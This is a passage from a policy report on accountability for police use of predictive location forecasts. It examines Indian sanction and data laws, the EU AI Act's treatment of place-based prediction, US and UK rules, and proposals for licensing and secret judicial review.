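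Even that much evidence is missing for Bastar. PUDR compared the 16 requirements with what was public about the killings there between January 2024 and March 2026, and its entry for 14 of them is "No record available". Police may have met some of these requirements without publishing anything, but families can't use a safeguard if they can't find out whether police followed it.

PUDR also argues that the rules are too weak for a campaign directed from the top. The investigator must outrank the head of the police party in the forest, but may be far junior to the inspector general who ordered the operation. This is a serious gap for forecasts because the most important decisions, such as approving an untested map, are made well above the patrol. Investigators should come from outside both the chain of command that approved the system and the one that carried out the search.

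As a remedy, PUDR proposes also applying international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. This would better protect civilians and prisoners, but it could weaken limits on killing, because the law of war lets forces attack enemy fighters who have not surrendered, while Indian police must try to arrest suspects. The Supreme Court took the stricter approach in 2016, in a case about 1,528 alleged fake encounters in Manipur. It rejected the government's argument that a "war-like" situation ruled out an inquiry, and held that excessive force must be investigated even if the victim was an enemy.

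### Commissions and human rights courts

Families can also turn to human rights commissions, though the national one has lost international standing. Joshi (2026), in *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC*, reports that an international alliance of such commissions lowered the national commission's rating from A to B for failing to meet standards on matters such as how members are appointed. In a December 2026 lecture, the Supreme Court judge Ujjal Bhuyan cited the commission's own figure of 192 encounter deaths in 2025.

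In September 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a rule in the state of Karnataka that lets victims, their representatives and eligible organisations go to special human rights courts without waiting for a commission to investigate, according to Hindustan Times' *Panel probe not prerequisite criteria for rights cases* (2026). Similar rules elsewhere would help families avoid the kind of delay seen in Assam.

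Petitioning a court can be risky. PUDR describes a petition by the activist Himanshu Kumar about alleged massacres in Chhattisgarh villages in 2009. The Supreme Court dismissed it in 2022, ordered Kumar to pay costs and left the authorities free to consider charges over the allegations. Courts need some way to deter false accusations, but villagers who can't see the police log may be unable to prove what happened to them.

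### Permission to prosecute

Even when investigators find a crime, the case may not go to trial. The Supreme Court closed the Oting case because the central government had refused sanction, the permission needed to prosecute. Section 6 of the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act requires sanction for both prosecutions and civil claims against soldiers. In January 2018 the defence ministry told parliament that it had received 50 requests for sanction from Jammu and Kashmir since 2001. It had refused 47 and not yet decided the other three.

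That Act does not apply in Jharkhand, but section 218 of the BNSS, India's code of criminal procedure, contains a similar rule. A court needs the central government's sanction before it can take up a case against members of the armed forces of the Union, including the Central Reserve Police Force, for acts connected with their official duties. State governments can extend this protection to their own police. The subsection on civilian officials makes sanction automatic if a request is not decided within 120 days, but the subsection on armed forces contains no such limit.

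Some legal protection is reasonable, because officers who face gunfire should not also face a malicious prosecution after every operation. In *Om Prakash*, which the PUCL order quotes, the Supreme Court said that "sanction must be a precondition" to prosecuting police. It added that there should be no prosecution without unimpeachable evidence that an officer's action was indefensible and vindictive. But the police hold most of the evidence, and the government that grants sanction may have ordered the operation. An independent body could screen out malicious cases just as well, if it had a deadline and had to give reasons that a court could review.

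A forecast may make it harder to sanction officers. They can point to a red area on a map as a sign of good faith, even if the map was wrong far more often than right. Whoever decides on a sanction should therefore see the map's test results and ask what other evidence the commander had.

### Indian data law and AI guidelines

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives people in the searched area little help. It lets the central government exempt any state agency on grounds such as national security and public order. Even without an exemption, the Act removes most individual rights when anyone processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence. A villager named in a tip would probably have no right to see or correct it.

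The Right to Information Act 2005 also exempts listed security organisations, including the Central Reserve Police Force. They must still release information about alleged human rights violations if the Central Information Commission approves. That exception may be the best way to obtain an old forecast after a disputed killing, but it would not help someone find out how accurate the forecasts were before one occurred.

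The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend principles such as fairness and accountability and suggest a database of AI incidents. They rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and a family could not sue a police force for failing to follow the guidelines. India therefore has almost no rules on what police must prove before using a forecast to decide where to send officers, although it has detailed rules on what must happen after police kill someone.

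### What the European Union bans and regulates

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone is harmed, but it largely does not cover forecasts about places. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. A system may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* therefore stresses that the Article does not ban crime forecasting in general.

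The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list place-based crime prediction as outside the Act's ban. The law firm Freshfields says this exclusion does not apply when a system uses location data to profile a person. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them, so the boundary between permitted and prohibited prediction is untested.

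Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which are regulated but not banned. For police, these include using more than profiling to judge whether someone will offend, assessing the past criminal behaviour of people "or groups", and profiling people during an investigation. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, test accuracy and build in logs and human oversight. Public bodies that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights. A burglary map that uses no information about individuals is not on the list.

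A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban in Article 5(1)(d) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including policing, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use in December 2027 |

National Law Review confirms the move to December 2027, and the European Union's amending regulation includes the 2030 deadline. A force that starts using a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the system's design could therefore have nearly three years before the duties apply.

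Two provisions of the amendment could help an outside reviewer. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI products. Developers and users may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when forecasts direct patrols whose records feed later forecasts. However, the provision does not require them to check for bias.

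### Is a named group a place or a set of persons?

A forecast of gang A's location produces a map, so a police force might call it place-based and claim that it is neither banned nor high-risk. The force would probably be right that it isn't banned, because the ban concerns predictions that someone will commit a crime, whereas the Jharkhand model estimates where existing suspects are.

The second half is much weaker. EU data protection law for police defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and expressly includes predicting "location or movements". The Jharkhand police diaries name the leaders of armed parties, so a forecast of a party's location is also a forecast of its leader's location. If police used such a forecast during an investigation, it would fit the high-risk category for profiling. The burglary map is different because it doesn't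 predict the movements of any particular burglar.

Police could reply that the model's inputs are dates and coordinates attached to a group's label, and that the group's membership changes. That argument is weaker because people can link the label to known individuals. Freshfields reports that the Commission also exempts predictions about companies and other legal entities from the ban, unless the real target is the people acting through them. The same reasoning should apply to an armed group, which doesn't exist apart from its members.

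The model could also qualify as high-risk under the wording about the past criminal behaviour of groups, but this is less certain because it uses a gang's past attacks to estimate its location, not to judge its conduct. The Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The guidance should state explicitly whether the wording covers this use.

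A police force could avoid the AI Act in two other ways. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, and governments often describe operations against armed groups in those terms. The Commission's guidance on what counts as AI also excludes some simple statistical predictions, and a basic kernel density map might be one of them. That argument would be harder to make for the Jharkhand model, which learns its settings from data. Neither exception depends on how dangerous a search is, and a good law would regulate the search however the location was chosen and whichever agency chose it.

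### American rules

US federal rules on AI cover only federal agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. It presumes that forecasting crime for law enforcement is high-impact. Agencies had a year to either introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, or stop using the AI. Senior officials can waive these requirements, and national security systems are exempt.

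Because the rule uses the phrase "principal basis", it might not cover the Border Patrol's traffic stops. If an algorithm flags a car and a local officer stops it for speeding, the agency can describe the traffic violation as the basis for the stop. The rule would work better if it covered any stop that would not have happened without a prediction.

Lawsuits leave a similar gap. A federal jury held a Texas county liable for its deputy's stop of Alek Schott, but drivers would find it much harder to win damages from a federal agent who supplied the tip. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a damages claim against a Border Patrol agent accused of using excessive force, and made most new damages claims against federal agents very difficult.

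Some cities have gone further than Washington. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ban covers predictions about where crime will happen as well as predictions about people. The city council can still approve a system if it finds that the system has peer-reviewed research behind it, will protect civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. In effect, the police must prove their case to elected politicians. The politicians may lack the skill to judge the evidence, and they have no power over a federal agency that sends tips to local officers.

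Recent state laws mostly deal with uses of AI other than forecasting. Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires officers to disclose the use of AI and keep the first draft. Virginia's 2025 law on number-plate readers is closer to forecasting, since police can normally keep the data for only 21 days, which makes it harder to build a record of someone's movements. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) found in June 2026 that state legislatures and police departments were still developing their rules.

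### Britain's map and the call for a ban

Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in February 2025. Its report *Automated Racism* found that 32 British police forces had used forecasts about places and 11 had used forecasts about individuals. Amnesty argued that both kinds repeat the bias in police records and lead to more stops in poor and minority neighbourhoods. The National Police Chiefs' Council defended targeted patrols in hot spots as a basic part of community policing. This is a fair defence of patrols, but it does not show that a particular forecast picks better places for them than last month's crime map.

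Six months later the government announced plans in the opposite direction, for an interactive map of England and Wales that would forecast where crime is likely. It wants the map by 2030 and has set aside an initial £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. These data concern people, although officials present the map as one of places, so it raises the same question as the Jharkhand model.

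Britain has no AI law that governs such forecasts. Police must follow data protection, human rights and equality law, and *Bridges* shows that a court can enforce these duties. But that case depended on someone knowing that police had used the software and being able to bring a claim. Residents rarely know when police are patrolling their street because of a forecast. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the map's error rates before police use it and requiring officers to record when the map leads to a search.

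### Ban, license or leave it to police?

People who want a ban argue that police have had more than a decade to show that forecasts work and have produced weak evidence, while the harm falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. A ban is also easier to enforce than a long list of safeguards that officers may ignore. The best reply is that police will still choose where to search, and without a forecast they would rely on habit, rumour and prejudice, which have no settings to examine or error rate to publish. This reply is convincing when the forecast has passed a test, but much weaker when the forecast is untested and may contain the same rumours in a form that looks scientific.

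Licensing is meant to keep the benefits of predictive policing. An independent body would test each system, approve it for named uses and withdraw approval if results were poor. The R Street Institute similarly sees promise in predictive policing if agencies confirm that it works and add safeguards. Critics reply that a licence can make a bad system look respectable, particularly if the inspectors depend on the police for data. They could also point out that some systems are nearly impossible to test, since a proper trial in Jharkhand would have taken years. The licensing body should refuse to license such systems, which means that honest licensing would often have the same effect as a ban on searches based on rare sightings.

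The case for police discretion is sound for operational decisions, such as choosing between two valleys on a particular morning. Commanders know the ground, must act within hours and can't explain their methods to people who might warn the group, and legislators can't foresee every operation. But these reasons don't justify letting the same commander decide whether the map is accurate enough to use, because that question is neither urgent nor a matter of local knowledge. Discretion is also easier to accept when someone can examine the decision afterwards, which secrecy often prevents.

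These arguments support different rules for different responses. Police could use a forecast from an unlicensed system to alert a camp, but they should need a licensed system to send extra patrols. The law should forbid any home search or attack based on the map alone.

### Reviewing secret operations

Police have good reason to keep tomorrow's forecast map from an armed group, but not from a judge with security clearance. Britain uses such judges to oversee surveillance. A minister's warrant to intercept someone's communications also needs a judicial commissioner's approval. The commissioners' office inspects how agencies use their powers and publishes an annual report. In India, a committee of senior government officials reviews interception, with no judge involved.

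A similar arrangement for location forecasts could work like this:

| When | What police provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Test results, settings and permitted uses | Cleared judge and technical expert, with a summary for the legislature |
| Before a home search | Evidence about that home apart from the map | Judge, or within 48 hours afterwards if police could not wait |
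| Every day | Digital fingerprint of the log | Court registry |
| After a death or serious injury | Full log, including the map, tips and destination | Independent investigators and the judge |
| Every six months | Searches, finds, injuries and deaths by district | Public |
| After a fixed period, such as three years | Old maps and their scores, without informants' details | Public |

Judges in secret hearings usually hear only one side. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The judges could not have considered facts that the FBI had left out. A review of forecasts would therefore need a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the residents, and inspectors who can take records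 from police computers instead of relying on what police choose to submit.

The lawyer for the residents would face limits as well. In British closed hearings, special advocates generally can't discuss the case with the people they represent after seeing the secret evidence. A villager might know that a supposed camp was a wedding party, but the advocate could not ask them about it. Investigators can reduce this problem by interviewing residents before opening the secret file.

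The publication date should be fixed in advance, and police who want a delay should have to persuade the judge. Otherwise officials can keep a failed forecast secret for as long as it embarrasses them. If a district had only one successful search, six-monthly figures showing that it began with a tip could expose the informant, so police could combine that district's figures with a neighbouring district's.

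Most of the groups in Jharkhand are gone, so police have little operational reason to hide which valleys the model marked there between 2019 and 2022. They could release those maps and scores now. They would still have to remove informants' tips, because former members have gone home and some may live near the people who informed on them.
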